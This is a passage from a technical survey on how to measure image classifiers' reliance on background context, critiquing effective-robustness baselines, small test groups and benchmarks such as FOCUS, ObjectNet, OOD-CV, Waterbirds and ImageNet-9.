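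Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend to similarity between models. Among the 66 ImageNet models they compared, a better model correctly classified nearly everything that a weaker one did. The weaker model was right and the better one wrong on less than 9% of pictures in every pair, and on less than 5% in 76% of pairs. In the extreme case, pictures would have the same order of difficulty for every model, and a better model would correctly classify everything a weaker one does, plus some harder pictures.

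This alone doesn't guarantee that models lie near a line. Suppose three such models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the ordinary set. If the pictures that only the better two can classify are very common in the shifted set, the scores there could be 50%, 90% and 90%. Mania and Sra prove that the models must lie near a line if the shift also doesn't change the frequency of such groups too much. A rare-context benchmark can easily violate this condition, because it deliberately collects pictures that are scarce in the ordinary set.

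A model with zero effective robustness is about as robust as the standard models used to fit the line, and those models may all rely heavily on context. If they all label cows on sand as camels, the accuracy predicted by the line already reflects those errors.

A training method can give a model positive effective robustness while lowering its accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but those built on ResNet50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in r that a training method produces.

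### When models learned from different data

A single ordinary test set works as a baseline if all the models learned from similar data. If they didn't, the choice of test set can change which models look more robust, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs with captions, and used the newly collected version of ImageNet as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the ordinary test, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models and looked more robust. With a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

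Each group gains when the ordinary test doesn't match its training data. A YFCC model scores lower on ImageNet than it would on its own kind of picture, so the line predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the model then exceeds. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each source of training data:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

The two ordinary accuracies are x and y, and the line becomes a plane. The researchers applied this method to 14 CLIP models trained on LAION, a collection of web images with captions. Over four shifted test sets, these models averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness with ImageNet as the only baseline and 0.00 with both baselines. The four sets include sketches and artistic renditions. ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, is the closest of the four to a rare-context test. On it,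 effective robustness fell from 4.2 points to 1.8 when both baselines were used.

This shows that a large apparent advantage can come from the choice of baseline, but it doesn't show that LAION training fails to help with rare contexts. The LAION test set may contain cows on beaches. If so, adjusting for accuracy on it would remove some of the ability that a rare-context benchmark is supposed to measure. The method also requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose data is private.

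*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fits one line to CLIP models and another to ImageNet models. Fitting a separate line for each family helps to compare models within it, but the distance between the two lines still reflects both robustness and differences in training data.

### When a straight line is the wrong baseline

A strong link between object and context can make the relationship between the two accuracies nonlinear. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets with a common group and a rare group. One dataset, from MetaShift, showed cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. When the training data linked label and context like this, rare accuracy plotted against common accuracy formed a crescent, even after the probit transformation. When one group was rare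 but not linked to the label, the transformation produced a straight line.

In a controlled test with CIFAR-10 images, the researchers strengthened the link while keeping the number of training images fixed, and the curve became more pronounced. In some parts of the curve, models with higher accuracy on the common group had lower accuracy on the rare one.

This is a serious problem for effective robustness on rare-context benchmarks, because they test the links between object and context. If the true relation is a curve, models of middling accuracy tend to fall on one side of a fitted straight line, and the best and worst models on the other. A model can then look unusually robust or fragile just because of its overall accuracy. It would be better to fit a curve, or to compare only models with similar values of c.

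Pooling groups of pictures with different accuracy trends can also produce a straight line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on camera-trap pictures from three of the locations in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* and tested them on a fourth. Across models, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.89. The researchers then searched for pictures that would reverse the trend. They found 1,000, about 16% of the shifted set, on which models that did better at the familiar locations tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.77.

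Salaudeen and colleagues chose the pictures with one set of models and checked them with another, so the result is unlikely to be a lucky find from searching thousands of pictures. Picking the most frequently misclassified pictures gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal either. However, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest included centred bobcats in daylight. The models may have relied on features visible only in clear daytime pictures, and some of those features could belong to the animal itself.

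A downward trend also does not prove reliance on context. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to produce one.

### Small groups of pictures

Rare contexts are rare in photo collections too, so benchmarks often have few pictures of each. Suppose a model correctly classifies 4 of 5 pictures of cows on beaches. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy on all such pictures could be very different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

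[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of pictures and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Correct answers | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

The Clopper–Pearson method, which Miller and colleagues use, is more cautious and gives 28% to 99.5% for 4 of 5.

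A gap is less certain than either accuracy because it contains the errors of both. With 100 pictures in each set, model A's gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, and model B's gap of 13 has a margin of about 13. If the two models' errors were independent, each set would need about 7,000 pictures for the two-point difference between their gaps to exceed its margin of error. Fewer would probably be enough when both models are tested on the same pictures, because they tend to fail on the same ones.

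Worst-group accuracy is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 25 test pictures. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 72% with four groups and about 58% with 100. Worst-group accuracy will therefore tend to be lower on benchmarks with many combinations of object and context, even for a model that is equally accurate in all of them.

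Small groups can also mislead researchers who use them to choose a model. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups used for this choice had only two pictures each. A poor model with a 30% chance of classifying each picture correctly gets both right 9% of the time, so among 20 such models with independent errors, there is an 85% chance that at least one scores 100%. The study found that scores on these small sets greatly overestimated the chosen models' test scores.

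### Averaging over classes

Pooling images from all classes can create an accuracy gap between common and rare contexts that doesn't exist within any single class. Suppose a model recognises 95% of dogs and 60% of spatulas, whatever the context. If the common set has 80 dogs and 20 spatulas, its accuracy there is 88%. If the rare set has 20 dogs and 80 spatulas, its accuracy there is 67%. This 21-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of classes. Computing the gap for each class and then averaging avoids this problem.

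In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet and found that averages over classes can still hide a lot of variation. To find misleading cues, they used a network whose internal features are relatively easy to interpret. For each class, people judged whether each of the five features that contributed most to the network's answer responded to the object or to something else, such as the water around an otter. They found at least one such "spurious" feature in 357 of the 1,000 classes.

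They then put these features' responses on a common scale and ranked the pictures in each class by response strength. The gap for a class is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation pictures minus the accuracy on the ten lowest. Averaged over the 357 classes, the gap was between 10 and 30 points for every model.

The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models' class gaps. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data affects its reliance on such cues far more than its design or training method does. This is plausible, since all the models except the CLIP ones were trained on ImageNet.

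Ten pictures per class is a small sample, and every model was tested on the same ten. If a picture of an otter on land is also blurred, many models will misclassify it, and the otter gap will grow for all of them. The particular pictures could therefore account for some of the agreement between models, and could also inflate the variance between classes relative to the variance between models. Averaging over 89 models doesn't remove this effect, but averaging over 357 classes removes much of it from each model's overall gap. Measuring each class gap on two separate sets of pictures would show how much the gaps depend on the choice of pictures.

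In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, so models did better without the usual cue. For car wheels, the cue was the body of a car, and accuracy was 54.2 points lower on pictures where the cue was strong. A picture of a whole car is a poor test of whether a model recognises a wheel, since "car" is also a reasonable answer. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked pictures contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked. Negative gaps cancel positive ones in an average, so a model could have an average gap near zero and still depend on context in many classes.

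### From a score to context reliance

Like the context gap, the other scores measure context reliance only if the common and rare pictures differ only in context. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate their annotation form with a picture of a cow in water at a beach. Besides the background, the annotator ticked five differences from typical cow pictures: the cow's pose, its colour, its small size in the frame, part of it being outside the picture, and another object partly blocking it. If a model misclassifies this photograph, any of the six differences could be the reason.

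*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts, calls measuring the performance drop from a shift "crucial but subtle", and its creators had to choose a suitable comparison set for each dataset. Taori and colleagues restricted their main tests to sets whose labels people had checked, so that an ideal classifier would be about equally accurate on the original and shifted images. They also cite evidence that people are about as accurate on the new version of ImageNet as on the original. Comparing human accuracy can reveal wrong labels or unrecognisable objects, but people may easily handle blur or small objects that still cause a model to make errors.

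Changing the formula can't make up for a poor match. If the rare pictures are also blurrier, a model trained on blurred images will have a smaller gap than other models and will probably lie above the fitted line, even if it relies on the background as much as they do.

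## Benchmarks made of real photographs

Since no formula can make up for poorly matched photographs, the meaning of a context gap depends largely on how researchers obtained them.

Real photographs have no cut edges or missing shadows, so editing can't explain a low score on them. But nobody can photograph the same cow, in the same pose and light, both in a meadow and on a beach. MetaShift and NOOCh sort photographs from existing labelled collections, and CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs, chose backgrounds partly by a CLIP model's errors. FOCUS, ObjectNet and OOD-CV gathered new photographs. FOCUS searched the web for rare scenes, ObjectNet paid people to stage them at home, and OOD-CV looked for pictures that are unusual in only one respect.

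### Building FOCUS

A search for "ship" returns almost only ships at sea. Kattakinda and Feizi reasoned that a search engine will still find rare scenes if the query names them. They combined each of ten kinds of object (truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, horse, deer, frog and bird) with phrases such as "in fog", "at night", "on snow" and "on water". A few queries were specific to one object, such as "ship on a dock" and "plane in a hangar". The searches returned about 37,000 images, many of which lacked the object or the setting.

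Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then gave each picture three kinds of label:

- time of day: day or night
- weather: sunny, partly cloudy, cloudy, foggy, raining or snowing
- location: any combination of forest, grass, indoors, rocks, sand, street, snow and water

Workers could also answer "none" if the picture gave no clue. Two workers labelled each batch of 25 pictures, which included two that the researchers had already labelled. The researchers kept the labels of whichever worker did better on those two. Two pictures are weak evidence of which worker was more accurate, although every worker had first passed a ten-picture test.

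Fog, rain and falling snow count as uncommon for every object. Night does too, except apparently for frogs, since the published totals add up only if night is common for them. For locations, Kattakinda and Feizi decided case by case, mainly by how few pictures they had. They admit that these choices are subjective, and they checked them with a method that compares a network's internal activity on a picture with its activity on ImageNet pictures. They set the method to flag 5% of ImageNet's validation pictures as unfamiliar.

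The check supports their choices only weakly. It flags 61.8% of the ships on water but 56.8% of the ships on streets, so the strange location looks slightly more familiar than the normal one. The high figures for ships on water and cats indoors (73.6%) also show that even the common half of FOCUS is very unlike ImageNet, and rare surroundings can't be the reason.

In the final set, 14,144 photographs have no uncommon attribute, 5,974 have one, 674 have two and 21 have three. These counts add up to 20,813, but the table that lists them gives a total of 23,902. Of the 6,669 photographs with at least one uncommon attribute, 83% have an uncommon location, so any overall score mostly reflects location.

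### Scores on FOCUS

The tested models choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while FOCUS has ten. Kattakinda and Feizi matched 226 ImageNet classes to the ten FOCUS classes, so any breed of dog counts as "dog". An answer from the other 774 classes always counts as an error. Kattakinda and Feizi gave CLIP the same 1,000 class names, each preceded by "a photo of".

They computed a separate gap for each attribute. Four of the eight models show the range:

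| Model | Time gap | Weather gap | Location gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 9 points | 23 points | 20 points |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| CLIP | 0 points | 17 points | 15 points |

The overall gap between photographs with no uncommon attributes and all the others ranged from 21.6 points for CLIP to 29.8 for ResNet50. EfficientNet-b7 was the most accurate model on photographs with no uncommon attributes, on those with one and on those with two. Kattakinda and Feizi suggest this is because it uses larger images, 600 pixels wide. If so, showing the object in more detail helps a good deal on this benchmark.

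The overall gaps are not quite consistent with the other gaps. Given the group sizes above, and assuming that no group of uncommon pictures is easier than the common ones, ResNet50's gaps of 9, 23 and 20 points imply an overall gap of at most about 26 points. Kattakinda and Feizi probably averaged the overall gaps differently from the others, so it is safer not to compare the two sets.

### What else lowers the score

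Fog appears in 575 of the 986 photographs with uncommon weather. It changes the scene around a car and also washes out the car itself. Darkness and falling snow hide detail too, as Kattakinda and Feizi point out. The weather gap would therefore be positive even for a model that ignored the surroundings. Fog could also make a model rely more on context, as poor visibility did in the cow calculation.

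The location gap is easier to interpret, but it too can reflect changes in the object's appearance. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 labels a cat in water "brown bear". A heat map of the regions that contributed most to this answer highlights the wet brown fur but not the head. The water caused the error by changing how the cat looks.

The attributes also overlap. Half of the photographs with uncommon weather also have an uncommon location, compared with a quarter of the other photographs. If an uncommon location lowers ResNet50's accuracy by about 20 points, the overlap explains about 5 of the 23 points in its weather gap. Weather and location would then have roughly equal effects, of 18 or 19 points each.

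CLIP's gap of zero at night has a similar problem. Vehicles make up two thirds of the night photographs that count as uncommon, but only about a third of the daytime ones. The formula pools all ten objects, so if CLIP recognises vehicles more easily than animals, the higher share of vehicles at night could cancel out a real effect of darkness.

FOCUS counts 774 of the possible answers as errors for every image. One of them is "seashore", which is a true description of a picture of a dog on a beach but is marked wrong, just like "brown bear" for a cat. Kattakinda and Feizi show a case where ResNet50 answers "seashore" and the water contributes most to the answer. They consider it plainly wrong because the scene is open sea, which is fair for that picture. But their rule also applies to pictures of beaches, where it treats an accurate name for the scene as a failure to recognise the object.

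The direction in which this biases the gap is unclear, because common scenes also contain things with ImageNet names, such as the traffic lights and parking meters around a car on a street. One remedy is to restrict the model to the 226 matched classes and take its highest-scoring answer among them. This helps distinguish a model that confuses one object with another, and still labels the dog a horse, from one that switches from "seashore" to "dog" because its scores already reflected evidence of the dog.

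Finally, some combinations have hardly any pictures. FOCUS contains 1,344 cats indoors and 296 planes on water, but only four planes in falling snow, two deer in rain, one frog in fog and no frogs in falling snow. The accuracy gaps by attribute are fairly precise because they rest on hundreds or thousands of photographs, but the accuracies for single combinations, which Kattakinda and Feizi show in large grids, are often imprecise.

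### Why training on FOCUS doesn't settle the matter

Kattakinda and Feizi also tried to improve the models by retraining the last layer of each network except CLIP on a random 70% of the photographs in FOCUS. When they tested on the other 30%, every model improved on uncommon pictures. ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, gained 40 points on pictures with one uncommon attribute and 56 on pictures with two. Kattakinda and Feizi take this as clear evidence that the models generalise better.

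The split doesn't support that conclusion, because about 207 of the 296 planes on water will be in the training set and 89 in the test set. The combination is then no longer rare in the network's training data. The experiment shows that a network can learn to recognise planes on water from pictures of them, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how the network handles contexts it hasn't seen.

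Part of the gain may be unrelated to context. During retraining, the correct answer is always one of the ten objects, so the network learns not to predict "seashore" or "dishwasher". This raises its score even if its representation of the object stays the same. Web searches also tend to return several pictures from the same source, and some of these may be in both the training and test sets.

A better experiment would train on all of FOCUS except the planes on water, then test on those. Retraining on common pictures alone would also show how much of the gain comes from learning the list of allowed answers. NICO++, a larger collection of photographs sorted by object and context, suits this kind of test. Many of its contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, recur across objects, so a researcher can train on some contexts and hold out others.

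### ObjectNet: staging the photographs

Web photographs have already passed through someone's decision to take and share them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, avoided this by paying people to photograph their own household objects according to random instructions. The procedure ran on the worker's phone:

1. The app described an object in a few words, such as a chair or a plunger, without showing a picture that might influence which one the worker chose.
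2. It assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object.
3. An animated box showed how to turn the object, and the worker lined up the real thing with the box on the screen.

The researchers collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000 after checking each one by hand. In 23% of the photographs collected, the worker didn't have the requested object and had photographed a screen instead. The final set covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. The licence forbids training on the photographs, and each has a red border one pixel wide so that other researchers can spot copies in a training set.

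ObjectNet mixes common and rare contexts, whereas the uncommon half of FOCUS contains only rare ones. Suppose most plungers in web photographs are in bathrooms. ObjectNet's random instructions put about a quarter of its plungers in each of four kinds of room, so the room carries almost no information about the object. A network that associates plungers with bathrooms gets some help from the background in one kind of room and is misled by it in the other three. In the uncommon half of FOCUS, the background would only mislead it.

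Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet models, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. The drop was about as large when they counted a model as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses.

This is one of the largest drops in the field, but the two sets of photographs differ in nearly every way. In ObjectNet, the rooms are different, and chairs also appear upside down and from above. The objects are ones the workers owned, photographed with phones in ordinary indoor light. P(context | object) and P(appearance | object, context) therefore both change a lot.

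To find out which changes mattered, Barbu and colleagues compared conditions within ObjectNet. For each object, they ranked the four rooms from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged over objects. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The spread was also 15 points for camera angle, and 20 for rotation. They conclude that these factors together account for much of the drop.

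Ranking the rooms separately for each object inflates the spread. Suppose ResNet-152 had the same chance of correctly classifying every photograph, whatever the object or room, and that this chance was 29%, its actual average on the shared classes. With about 160 photographs per object, or 40 per room, chance would still put the best room about 15 points above the worst on average. If objects differ in difficulty, chance would produce a somewhat smaller spread, but still most of the reported 15 points. For the three camera angles, chance would produce a spread of about 10 points. The published spreads therefore don't establish that the room matters. A fair test would pick each object's best and worst rooms using half of the photographs and measure the difference on the other half.

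Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly recovers to ordinary levels if they keep only the better-performing conditions. But ObjectNet has only 160 photographs of each object for 600 combinations of room, angle and rotation, so selecting the conditions where a model does well is close to selecting the photographs it classified correctly.

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to the ban on training. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight photographs per class raised its accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%. Accuracy reached 45% with 16 photographs per class and 50% with 64. On other datasets, eight photographs per class typically add about 37 points. They attribute the smaller gain to the controls on room, angle and rotation. That is possible, since eight photographs can't cover the 600 combinations of these. But small or partly hidden objects would also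 limit the gain, because a new last layer can't recover details that earlier layers have lost.

### What cropping changed

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often show a room with several things in it. A network that labels a picture of a mug on a desk "keyboard" may have correctly identified a keyboard next to the mug. Barbu and colleagues, however, describe the objects in ObjectNet as centred and rarely obstructed, and the pictures as often uncluttered. An earlier version of Borji's paper, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), acknowledged that nobody had measured the clutter. The drop in accuracy was similar when any of the network's top five answers could count as correct, so naming a neighbouring object can't explain all of it, although in a full room all five answers may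 be neighbouring objects.

Borji drew a rectangle around the target in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own runs on the full photographs. For bananas, average accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. The gain over the results published by Barbu and colleagues was only 10 to 15 points, because his scores on the full photographs were lower than theirs, perhaps since he classified each photograph once instead of averaging over altered copies.

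Context may not explain all 20 to 30 points of the drop, because a crop also enlarges the object, as it did for the camera-trap animals. Networks like these resize every input to 224 by 224 pixels. If a mug's rectangle is a third as wide and a third as high as the photograph, the mug is about 75 pixels across in the full picture and 224 in the crop, which gives it nine times as many pixels. The crop also centres the mug and removes the keyboard. Any of these changes could help a network that doesn't use context at all.

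A smaller experiment in the same paper separates some of the effects. Borji took 1,000 COCO photographs of ten kinds of object and trained one network on full pictures, one on crops, and one on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on black. He tested each on 300 new pictures of its own kind:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 66.9% |
| Crop around the object | 78.0% |
| Object alone on black | 80.3% |

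Cropping raised accuracy by 11 points. Blacking out the remaining background, which filled about 42% of the average crop, added another 2.3 points, or seven pictures out of 300. So most of the benefit came from cropping, which also enlarged the object and removed its neighbours. The training and test pictures had the same kinds of surroundings, so the experiment doesn't show how much a misleading background would reduce accuracy.

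Even with the crops, ObjectNet remained much harder than ImageNet. Borji estimates that adding 30 points to the best published score would still leave a gap of at least 15 points. Some of that gap comes from the photographs. While drawing the rectangles, he found printers in dim light, socks and shovels mostly covered by the hand holding them, and a pet food container that a viewer could identify only by reading its label. A few pictures had the wrong class label. Several classes are hard to tell apart in any setting, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths.

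Borji picked these examples by eye, so they don't show how common such pictures are. Barbu and colleagues had told the people checking the photographs to be lenient, because rejecting difficult ones would have biased the set towards easy ones. In a preliminary test, seven people were right about 95% of the time, but they were listing the objects in a scene, which is easier than giving the single name the benchmark requires.

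*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measures a picture's difficulty by the shortest time it can be flashed on a screen for people to identify the object in it. Matching common and rare photographs on this measure would remove much of the difference in visibility. It could also remove some of the effect of context, because people are slower to recognise objects in odd places.

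### How recent models score on ObjectNet

The 40-point drop belongs to ImageNet models of the 2010s. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a family of CLIP-type models from Meta, compares them with Google's SigLIP 2 and reports zero-shot accuracy on both benchmarks:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
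| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The largest models now score higher on ObjectNet's shared classes than on ImageNet, reversing the earlier gap. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) still uses the medium Perception Encoder as its strong model, so these figures are probably a fair guide to current models of this type.

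A negative gap can occur even if staged photographs are still harder than web photographs. Models choose among 1,000 names on ImageNet and presumably only the 113 shared ones on ObjectNet. With all 313 ObjectNet classes, the largest models' accuracy is about nine points lower. Errors in ImageNet's labels also lower its scores. According to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), the largest SigLIP 2 scores 85.0% on the original ImageNet validation set and 92.9% on a version with cleaner labels. Measured from 92.9%, the gap would be about five points, with ObjectNet lower as usual. This comparison corrects only ImageNet's labels, though ObjectNet has some wrong labels too.

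From the smallest SigLIP 2 model to the largest, accuracy rises by 7 points on ImageNet and 14 on ObjectNet. For the Perception Encoder, the rises are 7 and 16. The larger models have more parameters, but they also use sharper images, up to 384 pixels wide for SigLIP 2 and 448 for the Perception Encoder, compared with 224 for the small versions. The added resolution helps more when the object is small in the image, like a mug in the corner of a room. Some of the progress on ObjectNet may therefore come from a better view of the object, as the gain from Borji's crops did.

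Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest Perception Encoder's score by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and 0.2 on ImageNet. Videos often show an object from several sides, so the larger gain on ObjectNet could be due to its odd camera angles as much as to the rooms in its photos.

### OOD-CV: changing one thing at a time

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, tried to separate the factors that ObjectNet changes together. They chose ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes, buses, chairs and sofas, and took the training pictures from existing collections. For the test, they searched the web for pictures with an unusual context, pose, shape, texture or weather, and discarded by hand any that were unusual in more than one way. Three people also removed training pictures that looked too much like the test pictures.

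Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, enlarged the test set, adding pictures from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They also added a sixth factor, occlusion, by pasting animals, plants and people over 40 to 60% of the object. Both versions report the accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and then on the benchmark's own training set:

| What is unusual | First version | Larger version |
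|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Context | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| Shape | 73.2% | 68.7% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| Occlusion | not tested | 58.5% |

In the first version, context had the smallest effect of the five factors, at 6.5 points, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the classifier does not rely very much on contextual cues. In the larger version, an unusual context lowered performance by 18.8 points, more than any other factor except occlusion. The type of network and the definition of each factor were the same in both versions. The versions differed mainly in their photographs, and this was enough to move context from the smallest effect to the second largest.

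Neither figure is a good estimate of context reliance, because the researchers cropped every picture to the object before classifying it. Cropping keeps the object's size roughly constant, which neither FOCUS nor ObjectNet does, but it also removes most of the context. A bus nearly fills its rectangle, although a bicycle leaves plenty of background visible between the wheels. The first version's drop could be small because little context was left to mislead the network.

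The 18.8-point drop is harder to explain, since the crops removed most of the context there too. Other differences between the photographs probably contributed, perhaps including the mix of objects. Trains make up 22% of the ordinary test pictures but 5% of those with unusual contexts, while chairs rise from 8% to 15%. If Zhao and colleagues pooled all ten objects, some of the drop comes from having fewer trains and more chairs. Small groups are a problem here too, since the set has 289 buses in unusual contexts but only 29 dining tables, and only 12 sofas in unusual weather.

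A result from the first version also suggests that the context pictures differ in more than context. Training with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of a picture with the original, raised accuracy by 3.9 points on unusual contexts and by 2.4 on ordinary pictures. AugMix mostly makes the network less sensitive to changes in colour, contrast and texture, and adds no new surroundings, so the pictures with unusual contexts may have been unusual in those ways too. The distortions may also have made background textures a less reliable cue during training.

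Object detectors, which received full pictures rather than crops, had more trouble with context. In the first version, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 72.6% to 35.6% in unusual contexts, while its next-largest drop, for weather, was to 50.7%. This fits the idea that cropping hid the effect for classifiers. But a detector must also find the object, and many unfamiliar things in a scene make that harder even if the detector doesn't use the scene to classify it.

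The most useful result of OOD-CV may be what happens when pose and context are both unusual:

| Pose | Usual context | Unusual context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, first version | 85.2% | 78.7% | 6.5 points |
| Unusual, first version | 73.8% | 60.7% | 13.1 points |
| Usual, larger version | 83.9% | 65.1% | 18.8 points |
| Unusual, larger version | 76.1% | 43.5% | 32.6 points |

An unusual context lowers accuracy more when the object is also in an unusual pose, by a factor of about 2 in the first version and 1.7 in the larger one. Some increase is normal when accuracy is closer to 50%, because a given change in the evidence then flips more answers. Adding the separate effects of pose and context on the logit scale allows for this, and predicts 64% accuracy in the first version and 53% in the larger one when both are unusual. The actual scores were 61% and 44%, so an extra effect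 remains, especially in the larger version. The cow calculation predicts this for objects that are harder to recognise. ObjectNet's rotations, or the fog in FOCUS, could therefore make the same network look more dependent on context than it would be with a clear view of the object.

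## Benchmarks made of pasted or generated images

Researchers can edit a photo to change the context and keep the object. They can cut out a cow, paste it into a meadow and onto a beach, and run a classifier on both pictures. The cow has the same pose, colour and sharpness in each, so if the classifier gets only the meadow picture right, the change of background caused the error.

This holds only if the edit changes nothing else. Pasting can leave a visible edge around the cow, and the light on its back may come from the wrong side. What the researcher measures is therefore

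measured gap = effect of the context + (harm from editing the rare picture − harm from editing the common one)

A benchmark can use edited pictures to measure the effect of context if the editing degrades the common-context and rare-context versions equally. Comparing a pasted picture with an untouched photograph breaks this condition, because all the errors caused by pasting then count as an effect of context. Even equal degradation can make the accuracy gap between contexts larger than it would be on clean pictures, because a classifier relies more on the background when the object is harder to recognise.

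### Waterbirds

The best-known cut-and-paste design is Waterbirds, the source of the worst-group scores discussed earlier. Sagawa and colleagues started with CUB, a collection of bird photographs in which each bird is outlined. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then pasted each bird onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.

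In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. With 4,795 pictures in total and 56 in the smallest group, the four groups must have roughly these sizes:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 180 | 3,500 |

The validation and test sets, which *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists as having 1,199 and 5,794 pictures, have no such link between bird and background. In each set, half the pictures of each kind of bird show it on water and half on land, so even the rarest combination has several hundred test pictures.

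The average accuracy can mislead because Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the training set. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on this average, although it would get only half of the test pictures right and none in its worst group. The early-stopped standard network described earlier performed similarly, with 6.7% accuracy on its worst group.

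Using two kinds of bird and two kinds of background helps separate the effect of a mismatched background from the effect of a harder one. Forests may make any bird harder to classify than water does, because leaves hide its outline better. Suppose this lowers accuracy by 5 points and a mismatched background lowers it by 10. Moving waterbirds to land then lowers accuracy by 15 points, while moving landbirds to water lowers it by only 5. The average drop is 10 points, which is the effect of the mismatch alone. Worst-group accuracy doesn't average the two, so it would include all 15 points.

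Other artefacts don't cancel out, because they harm the rare picture more than the common one. For example, the outline of a floating duck stops at the waterline, so the duck looks right on a lake but legless in a forest. Each bird also appears on only one background, so the test compares groups of similar birds rather than the same bird on both backgrounds.

Some researchers use only the Waterbirds test set. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP-type models on it without training them on Waterbirds. The 95% link between bird type and background in the training set therefore can't affect the results, and any effect of the background comes from associations the models learned from captioned web images.

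### What pasting costs: ImageNet-9

Pasting can lower accuracy more than a change of context does. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made this measurable by editing the same photographs in several ways. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, insects, vehicles and fish, with 450 test photographs each. They used the GrabCut algorithm to separate most of the objects from their backgrounds, then removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, is the basis of the Backgrounds Challenge, a public contest.

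| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with a strip of the background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class |
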